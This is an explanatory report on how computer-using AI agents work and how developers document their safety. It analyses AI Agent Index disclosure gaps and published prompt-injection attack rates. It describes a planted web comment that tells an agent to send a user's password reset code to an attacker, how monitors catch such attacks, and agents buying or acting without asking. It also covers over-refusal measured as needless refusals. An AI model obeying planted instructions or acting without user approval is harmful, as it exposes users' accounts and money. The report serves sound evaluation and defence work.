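# Safety documentation and accountability for AI agents that operate computer interfaces

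## What is an agent that operates a computer interface, and what would its safety documentation cover?

A computer-using agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by operating a graphical interface (a web browser, a desktop or a phone) the way a person does. It reads the screen, then clicks, types and scrolls. An agent that operates a web browser is called a browser agent. People use computer-using agents to find flights, prepare bookings, fill in forms and update accounting records. Anthropic presented a model that could do this in 2024, and OpenAI followed with Operator in early 2025. By autumn 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all offered such agents to the public.

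*The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) describes agents as usually consisting of a large general-purpose AI model and "scaffolding", the software that gives the model planning, memory and tools. Without the scaffolding, the model is called the base model. The distinction matters for safety documentation because a company can test only the base model before selling the agent.

### The working loop

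Suppose a user asks an agent to buy a one-way train ticket from Leeds to York on Friday, arriving before ten. Google's *Computer Use*, a guide for programmers, splits this kind of work into four steps.

1. The software around the model sends it the user's request and a screenshot of the current screen, say the railway's home page.
2. The model returns an action. It might be a click at position 450 across and 120 down, on a grid of 1,000 by 1,000, with a short note of the purpose, such as opening the destination box.
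3. The software converts the position into pixels (648 across and 108 down, on a screen of 1,440 by 900) and performs the click.
4. The software takes a new screenshot and sends it back to the model, which returns the next action.

Then the cycle repeats. The agent types "York", opens the calendar, picks Friday, scrolls through the trains and enters the passenger's name. It stops when the model returns a message instead of an action, or when it reaches the programmer's limit on the number of rounds.

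The details vary by product. Anthropic's Chrome extension asks for permission to read the text of web pages, according to *Get started with Claude in Chrome*, so it does not depend on pictures alone. Anthropic's guide for programmers, *Computer use tool*, describes a version of the tool that lets the model return several actions at once for the software to run in order.

Only the software interacts with the railway's website, so whoever runs that software has the last chance to stop an action and is best placed to keep a record of it. The model's only evidence of what happened is the next screenshot. Anthropic warns that its model Claude sometimes proceeds as if an action had worked without checking, and suggests telling it to inspect a screenshot after every step. If a click meant for Friday lands on Saturday, an agent that doesn't check will buy the Saturday ticket.

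### Why clicking is different from calling a machine interface

Software can also buy a ticket without using the on-screen interface. Many services offer a programming interface, usually called an API, that lets other programs exchange data with them in a fixed format. For example, a program can send the origin, destination and date and get back a list of trains. Some companies are building such interfaces specifically for agents. Google's *The new era of browsing* announced Chrome's support for one, the Universal Commerce Protocol, which Google developed with retailers including Etsy and Target. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* advises users to prefer a connected app over the browser where the app can do the job. The advantage of clicking is that it works, at least in principle, on any site that a person can use, without a special interface.

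That reach is also a risk, because an agent in a signed-in browser inherits the user's login and can do roughly everything the user can do there, including changing the delivery address or cancelling last week's booking. An API key, by contrast, can carry narrow rights, such as permission to search for trains but not to buy tickets.

The agent also has to read pages that strangers wrote. A screenshot of a booking page can include adverts, reviews and pop-ups beside the timetable, and any of them may contain text meant to steer the agent. Hostile text can also reach an agent through an API, for example in an email fetched from a connected app, but a fixed format leaves less room for it.

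The railway's site receives clicks and keystrokes from an ordinary browser, much as it would from a customer. Some sites try to detect and block automated visitors. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting* explains that the company's cloud product now signs its requests so that sites can recognise them. Without such a signal, the site's operator may not know that an agent used the site.

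### Three places to run the agent

How much of this applies depends on where the agent runs. Products in this field come and go quickly, so the examples need dates.

An agent can work inside the user's own browser. For a while, the best-known example was ChatGPT Atlas, a full web browser with a built-in agent that could use sites where the user was already signed in. OpenAI launched Atlas on 21 October 2025 (Oreskovic, 2025, *OpenAI unveils its Atlas web browser in a bid to supplant Google*) and later announced in *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* that it would stop working on 9 August 2026. Google's auto browse feature and the Claude in Chrome extension, both available in 2026, work the same way. The agent needs no new passwords because it already has the user's sessions, but the same access can expose private information. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely*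 tells users that opening the side panel lets Claude see whatever the active tab shows, including private documents.

Alternatively, the developer runs the agent on a computer in the cloud. OpenAI's Operator became part of ChatGPT agent, which a September 2026 copy of its help page lists as no longer available. Its successor for browser tasks is the cloud browser in ChatGPT Work. This browser keeps its own cookies and cannot reach the tabs, saved passwords or sign-ins on the user's device. When the railway's site requires a login, the user types the password into a separate form that hides it from the model. The agent therefore starts with no access to the user's accounts, but this advantage shrinks with use because each session stays open for later tasks until it expires or the user clears it, and the agent can keep working after the user has shut the laptop.

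In the last arrangement, a business rents a model from Google or Anthropic and builds the rest of the agent itself. Google expects the business to supply an isolated machine for the agent to run on and the code that performs each click. It also recommends lists of permitted or forbidden sites, and logs of every prompt, screenshot, suggested action and executed action. Google labels its computer-use feature a preview and advises against using it for tasks that involve critical decisions, sensitive data or errors that can't be undone, but nothing in the loop enforces that advice. Anthropic asks its customers to tell end users about the risks and get their consent before turning on computer use.

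A single product can use more than one of these arrangements. According to *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, Google's Gemini Spark agent may use either the user's local Chrome or a remote browser, but only the local browser gives it access to all the sites where the user is already signed in.

### The parties

Five parties can be involved when an agent buys a train ticket. The model provider supplies the base model. The developer builds and offers the agent. The deployer is a business or organisation that provides the agent to its staff or customers. The user gives the agent its task. The site operator, here the railway, runs the website where the agent acts, and often has no contract with the developer.

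One company may hold several of these roles. When someone buys a ticket through ChatGPT on a personal plan, OpenAI is both model provider and developer, and there is no deployer. If a travel agency builds a booking agent on Google's model for its customers, Google is only the model provider, and the agency is both developer and deployer. The agency may know very little about how Google tested the model, and Google will know little about what the agency built around it.

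### How much the user still does

Agents also differ in how often they involve the user. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which an agent's design lets it operate without user involvement, and sort it into five levels by the role left to the user. Applied to the train ticket, the levels look like this:

| Level | User's role | Buying the ticket |
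|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | The user does the booking; the agent suggests a search or fills in a field on request |
| L2 | Collaborator | User and agent share the work, and the user can take over the browser at any moment |
| L3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks whether the user prefers the cheap train or the fast one; the user answers by message |
| L4 | Approver | The agent chooses the train and comes back only for a password or a yes to the payment |
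| L5 | Observer | The agent buys the ticket; the user can read the log or press an emergency off-switch |

Feng and colleagues mainly argue that the level is a design decision, separate from how capable the model is. They support this by describing how one imaginary computer-using agent would behave at each level with the same model, tools and request. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for grading the agents that companies build in-house, adopts the scale and calls for stricter governance at higher levels.

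Real products fit the rows less neatly. Feng and colleagues put Operator at L2. OpenAI's present cloud browser pauses only when it needs information, a sign-in or a confirmation, which is L4 behaviour, but it also lets the user take control, which is L2 behaviour. Users can also change the level. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes a "Skip all approvals" setting, under which the agent acts without pausing to ask and without any automatic check on its actions. Choosing this setting moves the agent most of the way to L5. Calling a product "L4" therefore means little without also stating its settings.

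### Prompt injection and the confirmation step

Prompt injection is text placed in a page, email or file that the agent mistakes for an instruction from its user. *ChatGPT agent*, OpenAI's help page for the retired product, gives an example. A user asks the agent to check the calendar and recent emails and find a restaurant for a group dinner. While searching, the agent reads a malicious comment on a web page containing instructions to fetch a password reset code from the user's Gmail and send it to an attacker's site. The attacker doesn't need to break into the mailbox because the agent already has access to it.

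Developers train their models to resist such text and add scanners that look for it. Anthropic's scanners run automatically on the screenshots that its computer use tool returns, and customers have to contact support to turn them off. Google's scanner blocks the action when it finds hidden instructions, but it is off unless the programmer turns it on. Neither company claims to have solved the problem. Anthropic says that Claude will in some circumstances follow commands it finds in content even when they conflict with the user's instructions, and that logging the agent in to applications makes a bad outcome more likely.

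The confirmation step, where the agent must stop and get the user's approval, is a backstop against both mistakes and attacks. In the ticket example, the agent selects the train, fills in the passenger details, and stops before clicking "Confirm Purchase". Google's sample instructions for programmers also have the agent finish the preparation and then ask before taking an irreversible action.

A confirmation step works only if the software carries it out. Google's service can flag an action as needing approval, but the business's own code has to ask the user. The example code in Google's guide has a placeholder that prints the warning and then continues, so a programmer who copied it without adding the question would ship an agent that never asks for approval. Anthropic also tells customers to check before each action in a batch, since one batch can complete a multi-step purchase.

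Feng and colleagues point out that bored users may approve actions without reading them, and that an agent may not reliably know which actions are consequential enough to ask about. Google warns on its help page for auto browse that the agent might complete a purchase without permission.

### The documents, and what they would need to cover

Developers describe all this in several kinds of document. In a model card, a format that dates from 2019, a model provider summarises a base model's purpose, test scores and shortcomings. A system card is a longer published report on the safety testing of a model or a product. Readers can't tell from the title alone which of the two the developer tested, so it helps to check whether a system card is agent-specific, meaning that it covers the agent as deployed. An agent-specific card would ideally report an attack success rate, the share of test attacks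 that make the agent do what the attacker wants, for a stated number of attempts.

Engineering posts explain how a particular defence works, and companies often publish them to coincide with a launch. For example, Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* describes defences against prompt injection and gives them as the reason for releasing the product widely. Such a post may contain good evidence, but it is also an announcement. Help pages explain how to operate the product and what can go wrong. They can describe the kinds of failure openly, as Google's does, without indicating how often each one happens. They also make poor records, because companies overwrite them. The September 2026 copy of OpenAI's page on ChatGPT agent says at the top that the product is gone, but a few lines later lists the plans on which it is "currently available". Terms of service are a contract that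 sets out what the user may do and who carries which risk, and they involve no testing.

A thorough report on the base model would help but could not replace one on the agent. A model that resists planted instructions in the laboratory gives the product a better start, but the agent's behavior also depends on its tools and surroundings. Feng and colleagues therefore propose that an outside body certify an agent's level of autonomy, and that the certificate lapse whenever either changes. A new tool that can edit a database, for example, creates new situations in which the agent ought to seek approval. They argue this from examples and ran no experiment, so the size of the effect is unknown, but existing products strongly support the point. A menu setting determines whether the same Claude model asks before paying for a ticket, and one line of code determines whether the same Gemini model works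 with an injection scanner. A session left open from last month can also give the agent access that no test of the base model included.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction in its catalogue of 30 agents, recording features of each agent but not of its underlying model. For the ticket-buying agent, adequate documentation would list the base model and its version, the browser and accounts the agent can reach, and its default permissions. It would report how often planted instructions succeeded under those defaults, and how often the agent paid without asking. It would also be dated and explain what the agent keeps after the task ends and how the user can stop it midway.

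## How much do developers publish about these agents, and is it less than for others?

The public record on most agents falls well short of that standard. The best count comes from the 2025 AI Agent Index, which covers what developers had published about 30 agents by the end of 2025. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Documenting Technical and Safety Features of Deployed Agentic AI Systems*, looked for eight kinds of safety information on each agent and found nothing for 135 of the 240 items. Agents in the Index's browser category had more gaps than chat assistants and slightly fewer than business software. But the browser category has only five agents, and moving one more product into it would remove about two-thirds of the difference from chat assistants.

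### How the researchers built the Index

The team asked several AI research tools for candidates, got 95 names, and screened them. An agent qualified only if it could carry out most of a task by itself, make at least three tool calls without help, change something outside the conversation, and handle loosely worded requests. It also needed a large audience or a significant company behind it, and either 10,000 searches or a developer worth $1 billion was enough. It had to be publicly available, general-purpose, and usable without programming skills. That last condition excludes agents that a business builds for itself on a rented model, so the Index doesn't cover agents like the travel agency's booking agent.

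Each agent has 45 fields, from price and legal entity to memory and emergency stops, for 1,350 cells in total. Seven authors filled them in, each taking particular fields across all the agents, and a second annotator reviewed every cell. The annotators resolved discrepancies in 37 cells by discussion. They relied on public material such as documentation, demos, papers and terms of service, and ran no tests, so an entry can show that a developer has described a defence but not that it works.

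On 12 December 2025 the team sent the companies its draft entries and gave them until 11 January 2026 to correct them. Only 23% replied, and the team received substantive comments on 4 of the 30 agents. A blank means that the annotators found nothing public, and the developer is best placed to correct it by sending a link. Most developers didn't do so when given the chance, which makes the blanks more credible, though a busy company may simply have ignored the email.

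### What was missing

The University of Cambridge's press release on the Index, *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, lists the eight safety fields. The table shows them alongside the overall figures from Staufer and colleagues.

| Safety field | What belongs in it | Result for the 30 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrails | Measures against harmful actions | 9 have none documented |
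| Sandboxing | Running the agent in a closed-off environment | 9 document it |
| Risk evaluation | Which kinds of risk the developer assessed | 7 have system cards covering risks such as misuse |
| Safety evaluations | The developer's own tests and their results | 25 disclose no results |
| Third-party testing | Outside tests of the agent, excluding general compliance audits | 23 have no information |
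| Benchmarks | The developer's own scores on capability tests | 9 report them |
| Bug bounty | A reward scheme or reporting channel for security flaws | 18 have one |
| Known incidents | Safety incidents and reported flaws in 2025 | 8 have at least one |

Many developers describe a guardrail or pay outsiders to find bugs, but only five of the 30 agents had any published results from the developer's own safety tests.

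The results in the table can't all be counts of empty cells. If they were, the seven fields other than risk evaluation would account for 133 of the 135 blanks, leaving only two for risk evaluation. That would mean 28 of 30 developers stated which risks they had evaluated, which is hard to believe when only seven agents had system cards covering them. Some of the figures must apply a stricter test than whether the cell contains any text. For example, if 23 agents have no information on third-party testing, seven have some, but Staufer and colleagues name only three with documented testing (Claude, ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding agent Codex). HubSpot's Breeze, a tool for building business agents, may be one of the partly documented cases. An outside firm carried out a penetration test on it, but HubSpot published neither the method nor the results.

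Developers publish safety frameworks, their company-wide policies on managing AI risk, more often than test results, and refer to one for half of the agents. Ordinary information security certificates are more common still, and only five agents had no documented security compliance standard. These certificates can assure a buyer that a vendor looks after customer data, but they don't show how often an agent follows an instruction planted in a web page.

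### Four system cards, or two

Staufer and colleagues report four agent-specific system cards, for ChatGPT Agent, Codex, Claude Code (Anthropic's coding agent) and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. According to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details* page, developers disclose any safety evaluation of the agent itself for only four of the 13 agents with frontier levels of autonomy.

Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, one of the four, has no row of its own among the 30 agents. In a case study, Staufer and colleagues count only two systems in the Index with a dedicated agent-specific card, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. The sample entry for Claude Code may explain the difference between four and two. Claude Code is the only agent with information in all eight safety fields, but for the risks evaluated, the evaluation results, the third-party testing and the benchmarks, its entry cites the system card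 for Opus 4.5, a base model. That card includes a section on misuse of agents and an outside benchmark of attacks on tool use, so the annotators had some reason to accept it, but it is not a report on Claude Code with its default permissions.

On the stricter count, both dedicated cards cover computer-using agents, which is some evidence against the idea that developers publish least about such agents. Neither product is in the Index's browser category, so neither card improves that category's score.

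### Do browser agents have the worst documentation?

The claim that developers publish less about agents that operate computer interfaces than about other agents dates from the Index's first release, in February 2026. In that release, 64% of safety fields were missing in the browser category, 63% in the enterprise category (platforms on which businesses build and run agents) and 43% in the chat category. The revised paper gives different figures.

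| Index category | Agents | Safety cells | Missing in revised paper | February rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser | 5 | 40 | 24 (60%) | 64% |
| Enterprise | 13 | 104 | 69 (66%) | 63% |
| Chat | 12 | 96 | 42 (44%) | 43% |

So browser and enterprise agents changed places, and the claim is out of date. It was weak even in February, when the two categories were one point apart, because the browser rate covers only 40 cells (five agents with eight fields each) and a single cell moves it by 2.5 points. The revised ranking is only slightly more robust, since three more blanks would take the browser category to 27 of 40, or 67.5%, and put it back in last place. The gap between browser and chat agents is much wider, at 16 points, and remained after the revision.

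The figures may have changed because the February version counted nine fields per agent instead of eight. The February browser rate of 64% is impossible with 40 cells (five agents with eight fields each), since 25 blanks make 62.5% and 26 make 65%. The ninth field may have been a duplicate incidents column. In the conference version of the paper by Staufer and colleagues, the overview chart has two neighbouring columns whose labels both begin "Any known in", and the website words its question about incidents differently for different agents. If a duplicate column had been empty for all five browser agents, the count would have been 29 of 45, or 64%, instead of 24 of 40. The other February rates also fit nine fields, as 74 of 117 for enterprise agents and 46 of 108 for chat agents.

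This is an inference from arithmetic, and there are other ways to get 64%. For example, dropping one cell as not applicable would give 25 of 39. Corrections to individual entries may also have contributed. Other totals do differ. One caption gives 198 blank cells across the whole Index, while another caption, the conference version and the website give 227. The complete annotations are on the data archive Zenodo in a spreadsheet-readable format, so readers can compare the files cell by cell.

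### What happens if the categories change

The Index sorts agents by how people mainly use them, so the computer-using agents are not all in one category. The browser category includes agents that run directly on a desktop or phone, such as ByteDance's UI-TARS-desktop and Alibaba's Mobile-Agent, alongside ChatGPT Atlas, Opera Neon and Perplexity's Comet. Some agents that operate a screen are in other categories. Staufer and colleagues count seven agents whose advertising emphasises operating a browser or other graphical interface, some of them chat products.

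The clearest case is ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes as carrying out tasks through a remote visual browser. It is in the chat category because users reached it through ChatGPT. Its Index entry has information in seven of the eight safety fields, far more than the average for either category. If it is counted as a browser agent instead, the browser agents have 25 of 48 safety fields blank (52%) and the remaining chat agents have 41 of 88 blank (47%). Moving this one product reduces the gap between the categories from 16 points to between five and six.

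The Index inconsistently classifies Browser Use, an agent that its maker advertises as browsing "like a human". The website and the chart of missing safety fields list it under enterprise, but the paper's discussion of autonomy counts it with Comet as "2/5 browser agents". Browser Use could in principle have anywhere from zero to eight blank safety fields, but even this range permits a partial answer.

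| Grouping | Computer-using group | Remaining chat agents | Remaining enterprise agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the revised paper | 24 of 40 (60%) | 42 of 96 (44%) | 69 of 104 (66%) |
| With ChatGPT Agent | 25 of 48 (52%) | 41 of 88 (47%) | 69 of 104 (66%) |
| With ChatGPT Agent and Browser Use | 25 to 33 of 56 (45% to 59%) | 41 of 88 (47%) | 61 to 69 of 96 (64% to 72%) |
| With ChatGPT Agent, Manus and Kimi OK Computer | 39 of 64 (61%) | 27 of 72 (38%) | 69 of 104 (66%) |

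If ChatGPT Agent and Browser Use are both counted as computer-using agents, the group has fewer gaps than enterprise agents, whatever the entry for Browser Use contains. It still has more gaps than chat agents unless Browser Use has at most one. So few would be remarkable for a small developer, since the average in the field is four and a half gaps.

The last row of the table shows how far the answer depends on which agents count as computer-using. The Index classes Manus and Kimi OK Computer, made by Moonshot AI, as chat agents, and they have the least safety documentation in it, with seven blanks each. Whether they do enough of their work on a screen to count as computer-using agents is a matter of judgement. If they are included along with ChatGPT Agent, computer-using agents are documented much worse than chat agents, and the gap is wider than in the paper. If, of these three, only ChatGPT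 Agent is included, the two groups are documented about equally well.

Enterprise agents seem to have the weakest public record on these eight fields. Computer-using agents probably do worse than chat agents, but 30 products are too few to show by how much. The differences within each group are larger than those between groups. ChatGPT Agent has one blank field, Comet has four and Manus has seven. A buyer can judge how much is likely to be published better from who built an agent than from whether it operates a computer interface. Staufer and colleagues found the fullest reporting at OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft.

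### The five agents in the browser category

Comet is a browser with a built-in agent. Its entry in the AI Agent Index has nothing on sandboxing, internal safety results, third-party testing or benchmarks. The entry does cover guardrails against prompt injection, which is also the risk it lists as evaluated, as well as a bug bounty and known flaws. The flaws include a successful prompt injection by researchers at Brave, a rival browser company, and a hidden interface that could run commands on the user's computer, outside the browser.

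Staufer and colleagues describe Comet as combining the highest autonomy in the Index with minimal safety disclosure. The evidence for its autonomy is thin. The annotators rated it L4 to L5, noting that they hadn't come across a situation in which it asked for approval and so couldn't tell which level applied. Comet has four blank disclosure fields, slightly fewer than the average for all 30 agents, but its record looks poor because of which fields are blank. Perplexity has published research on reducing prompt injection, but Staufer and colleagues found no evaluation method or results for Comet itself. If an annotator had accepted the research as an evaluation, the share of blank fields for the whole browser category would have fallen to 57.5%.

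The AI Agent Index's *Opera Neon* entry also has four blanks, for the risks evaluated, internal results, third-party testing and benchmarks. Opera blocks its agent from high-risk pages such as banking sites, runs a bug bounty and has dealt with a prompt injection flaw reported through Bugcrowd. Sandboxing is marked "yes", but Opera's cloud-hosted virtual machine is for Neon Make, a feature that works "beyond the browser". Neon Do, the feature that operates web pages, runs locally in the user's own browser, so the documented sandbox does not protect against its actions. A stricter annotator could have counted sandboxing as a fifth blank.

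Comet and Opera Neon together account for 8 of the category's 24 blanks. The other 16 belong to ChatGPT Atlas, UI-TARS-desktop and Mobile-Agent, which average more than five blanks each out of eight cells. None of these three is on the paper's list of agents with known incidents, which explains three of the 16 blanks. None is on its list of agents with documented third-party testing either.

Atlas stands out because its developer, OpenAI, had published a detailed card for ChatGPT Agent in July 2025, three months before launching Atlas. At the end of the year, Staufer and colleagues still found no agent-specific card for Atlas. They did record some controls, including a "watch mode" in which the user supervises sensitive steps. They placed Atlas at autonomy levels L2 to L4, below the L4 to L5 they give for browser agents in general, so the five agents differ in autonomy too.

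Alibaba and ByteDance have open-sourced the software frameworks of Mobile-Agent and UI-TARS-desktop, so a competent outsider can inspect some of what the Index leaves blank. The annotators read the documentation and introductory files of open-source agents but did not analyse the code, so a safeguard that exists only in the code would not appear in an entry. Some Chinese developers have also published research papers on how well their agents use a computer. Staufer and colleagues mention these papers but don't treat them as system cards. However, neither Alibaba nor ByteDance publishes a company-wide safety framework, and Mobile-Agent is one of four agents that can act autonomously without any documented way for the user to stop them.

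The two entries described in full describe what Perplexity and Opera say they have built and what outsiders have broken. Neither includes an attack success rate from the developer's own tests of the finished product, or any sign that an independent tester has measured one.

### What a blank means

The annotators wrote "None found" when they found no public information, "None" when they confirmed that the thing does not exist, and "Not applicable" when the question makes no sense for that agent. All the blanks in the Comet and Opera Neon entries are "None found", so Perplexity may have tested Comet, and Opera may have commissioned an audit, without publishing the results.

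The Index's overview chart uses the same colour for "None" and "None found", so readers can easily miss the distinction. It shades the other cells by the length of the entry, with the darkest shade for entries of more than 50 words. A long entry may be more complete, but nobody has graded the quality of what it describes. A developer could fill a blank cell by publishing one vague paragraph.

Two of the eight fields also fit badly as safety documentation. Benchmarks mostly measure what an agent can do, so a developer that publicizes its scores gets a better safety record. Known incidents also make an agent's record look more complete. ChatGPT Agent's only blank is in the incidents field, where the annotators found none, while Comet and Opera Neon have that field filled because outsiders discovered flaws in them. If the eight agents with incidents named in the paper are the only ones with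 an entry in that field, removing the field gives missing rates of 21 in 35 for browser agents (60%), 59 in 91 for enterprise agents (65%) and 33 in 84 for chat agents (39%). The ranking stays the same, so the incidents field doesn't determine it, although the field does make any single agent's score less meaningful.

Existing documents may be missing from the Index for other reasons. The annotators searched only in English and Mandarin. The Index also uses only public information, so it would not include test reports that enterprise vendors may give customers under confidentiality agreements. Such reports would help a large corporate buyer but not the railway whose website the agent visits.

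### Change over time

The first edition of the Index, covering 2024, documented 67 agents and also found little public information on safety. Comparing percentages between the two editions can't establish a trend, because any difference could come from changes to the Index itself. Staufer and colleagues changed the criteria for inclusion, cut the number of agents by more than half and kept only nine fields unaltered. The first edition also included agents from academic groups, which were more willing than companies to answer questions.

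There seems to be no comparable count of the products on sale in 2026. The revised paper and the conference version, which appeared in the first half of the year, both describe disclosure as of 31 December 2025. Since then OpenAI has withdrawn Atlas and ChatGPT agent, so the computer-using agent with the fullest safety documentation in the Index is no longer available. ChatGPT Work's cloud browser, Claude in Chrome and Google's auto browse have no separate entries. A developer may have published much more, or much less, about the product that replaced the one in the table.

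## What do the published safety documents report?

Developers' own documents suggest that between January 2025 and September 2026, computer-using agents became much harder to hijack and less likely to spend money or send out data without permission. Both improvements are probably real, but their size is harder to determine because each company writes its own tests, counts attempts in its own way and decides which safeguards to leave on. OpenAI's and Anthropic's system cards include rates, while the posts about Meta's Muse, Anthropic's Claude Duet and the agent in Google's Chrome mainly explain how the safeguards work.

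### Four measures from the first system card

OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (January 2025) is a good introduction to what a developer can measure, although Operator no longer exists and its scores are only of historical interest. OpenAI organised the card around three ways a task can go wrong: the user asks for something harmful, the model makes a mistake, or the website is hostile.

The usual measure of how an agent handles harmful requests is its refusal rate, the share of harmful tasks it declines. Operator refused 97% on an internal OpenAI test of agent-specific harms, such as buying illicit items. An agent can reach a high refusal rate by refusing nearly everything, so a measure of overcaution is also needed. In OpenAI's separate test for this, Operator avoided needless refusals only 55% of the time, compared with 90% for GPT-4o, the chat model it is built on.

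Anthropic's reported refusal rates on malicious computer-use tasks are lower than Operator's. *Hardening the Agentic Perimeter*, CoderLegion's secondary account of Anthropic's tests, gives rates of 88.3% for Claude Opus 4.6, 88.4% for Opus 4.5 and 77.7% for the smaller Haiku 4.5, all without extra safeguards. The difference doesn't establish that Operator in 2025 was safer than Claude in 2026, because each company wrote its own harmful tasks, and a test with more borderline requests gives a lower rate. Comparisons among Anthropic's models are sounder. Opus 4.6 did no better than Opus 4.5, and Haiku 4.5 scored more than ten percentage points below both.

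OpenAI tested Operator on 100 everyday tasks, such as purchases and email management, with its safeguards off. It made 13 errors, eight of which users could have reversed within minutes. The other five were an email to the wrong person, a medication reminder with the wrong date, a wrong item in a food order and two cases in which the agent removed labels from a batch of emails. With only 100 tasks, five serious errors are compatible with a true rate of about 2% to 11%.

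The main defence against mistakes is the confirmation step, in which the agent stops to ask the user before acting. Operator's average recall, the share of cases needing confirmation in which it asked, was 92% on 607 tasks in 20 risky categories. Recall does not penalise unnecessary questions, so an agent that asked before every click would score 100%, even though its user would soon stop reading the questions.

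OpenAI also estimated that confirmations reduce risk by about 90%. If the two figures describe the same kinds of mistake, users would have to catch roughly 98% of the errors the agent showed them. That seems optimistic, because people who hand over a task often do so to avoid thinking about it.

Developers measure an agent's vulnerability to hostile websites by the attack success rate. OpenAI tested its agent on 31 prompt injection scenarios that had fooled earlier versions of the model. The attack success rate was 62% with no defences, 47% with protective instructions alone, and 23% for the final version. A separate monitor watched the screen and paused the agent when it detected a possible attack. It caught 76 of 77 attacks from red-teaming sessions, in which testers play the attacker.

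The share of attacks that would get past both the model and the monitor can't be calculated from these figures alone. 23% of attacks got past the model and about 1% got past the monitor, but the two tests used different attacks. Multiplying the rates to get 0.2% assumes that the monitor is as good at catching the attacks that fool the model as it is at catching the rest, and a well-disguised instruction could fool both. OpenAI's manual review is more reassuring because it found only one truly concerning case among the scenarios that still worked, and the monitor caught it.

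The monitor's score also depends on which attacks testers have already thought of. After one red-teaming session turned up new attacks, OpenAI raised the monitor's recall (the share of test attacks it caught) from 79% to 99% within a day.

The monitor also flagged 46 of 13,704 harmless screens, or about one in 300. If one screen in 10,000 contained a real attack, the monitor would raise about 34 false alarms for every true one, and users would learn to dismiss them. OpenAI reports a precision of 90%, meaning that nine in ten alarms were genuine, but attacks made up a much larger share of its test set than one in 10,000.

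Some of Operator's safety came from its limitations. OpenAI tested whether Operator could help with steps in making a biological agent, and it succeeded on 1% of the tasks. In one task, it reached the right page for an Ebola gene sequence in all ten runs but then failed to read or count the letters correctly. OpenAI rated the risk "Low". A model that reads more accurately could make that rating out of date, so OpenAI has to repeat the test for each new model.

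### Why attack success rates rarely compare

By September 2026 there were many more published attack rates. The figures below come from OpenAI's Operator card, its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers the company's flagship model, and Anthropic's post on defences in its Chrome extension. The rest come from three press reports on Anthropic's system cards: *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, both from The Decoder, and a VentureBeat article. Several of the tests use attacks from Gray Swan, an outside security firm.

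| What the developer tested | Attacks or attempts | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Operator, January 2025 | 31 fixed scenarios | 23% |
| Claude in Chrome with Opus 4.5, late 2025 | Adaptive attacker, 100 attempts per environment, rate per attack | 1.4% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan test | 1, 10 and 100 attempts | 4.7%, 33.6% and 63% |
| Opus 4.6 on a graphical interface, February 2026 | 1 and 200 attempts, no safeguards | 17.8% and 78.6% |
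| Opus 5 as a browser agent, July 2026 | 129 scenarios | 0% |
| Opus 5, Gray Swan test | Up to 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Gray Swan test, September 2026 | Up to 15 attempts | 8.5% |

A developer could truthfully report very different attack success rates for the same agent, depending on how many attempts each rate covers. Suppose a single attack succeeds 1% of the time and attempts are independent. Each attempt fails with probability 0.99, so the probability that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99^15, or about 14%. For 100 attempts, it is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

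Attackers on the web can make many attempts. Someone who plants a comment on a popular page can target every agent that reads it, then plant another with different wording the next day.

The table's figures for Claude in Chrome (1.4%) and Astra (8.5%) are not directly comparable. Anthropic counted the share of individual attacks that worked, while OpenAI estimated the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts. If attempts were independent, Claude in Chrome's 1.4% per attack would become 19% over 15 attempts, and Astra's 8.5% would become 0.6% per attack, which would make Astra look safer. That ranking is no more trustworthy than the one based on the published figures, because the attacks were different and Astra is the newer model by most of a year.

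Real attempts aren't independent either. From a first-attempt rate of 4.7%, the formula predicts a 38% chance that at least one of ten attempts against Opus 4.5 would succeed, and a 99% chance for a hundred attempts. The Decoder reports measured rates of 33.6% and 63%, probably because some scenarios fail early while others withstand almost every attempt. For Opus 4.6, the formula predicts 86% within ten attempts, but the measured rate was still below 79% after two hundred. The calculation shows how quickly small risks can add up, but it can't convert one published rate into another, so the developer has to run the longer series and publish the results.

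OpenAI tested Operator on a fixed list of 31 attack scenarios that it already knew about and could train against. Anthropic used an adaptive attacker, which tried and combined many techniques known to work and is harder to stop than a fixed list. A low attack success rate on a fixed list may mean only that the developer fixed the items on it. Such a list can also overstate vulnerability, since OpenAI chose the 31 scenarios because older versions had failed them.

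The success rate of prompt injection also depends on the interface. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attempts against Opus 4.6 failed in a constrained coding environment, even without safeguards. When the same model used a graphical interface with extended thinking, nearly a fifth of first attempts succeeded. Adding safeguards lowered the attack success rate after 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%. A claim that a model resists prompt injection therefore may not hold when the model operates a graphical interface.

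### How far prompt injection has receded

The best evidence of progress comes from tests in which one company ran the same attacks on several versions of its agent. Anthropic did this for Claude in Chrome and distinguished the model's effect from that of the safeguards around it.

| Model in the extension | No safeguards | Original safeguards | Improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
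| Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

The original safeguards barely helped. The improved ones cut the rate by about four-fifths for every model, a larger reduction than switching from the weakest model to the strongest. Opus 4.5 had a rate of 8.0% or 1.4% depending on the software around it, and a card on the base model alone would have missed that difference. Each figure is based on about 2,200 to 3,200 attempts. At 100 attempts per environment, that could mean only two or three dozen environments, far fewer than the number of different pages an agent encounters in a week.

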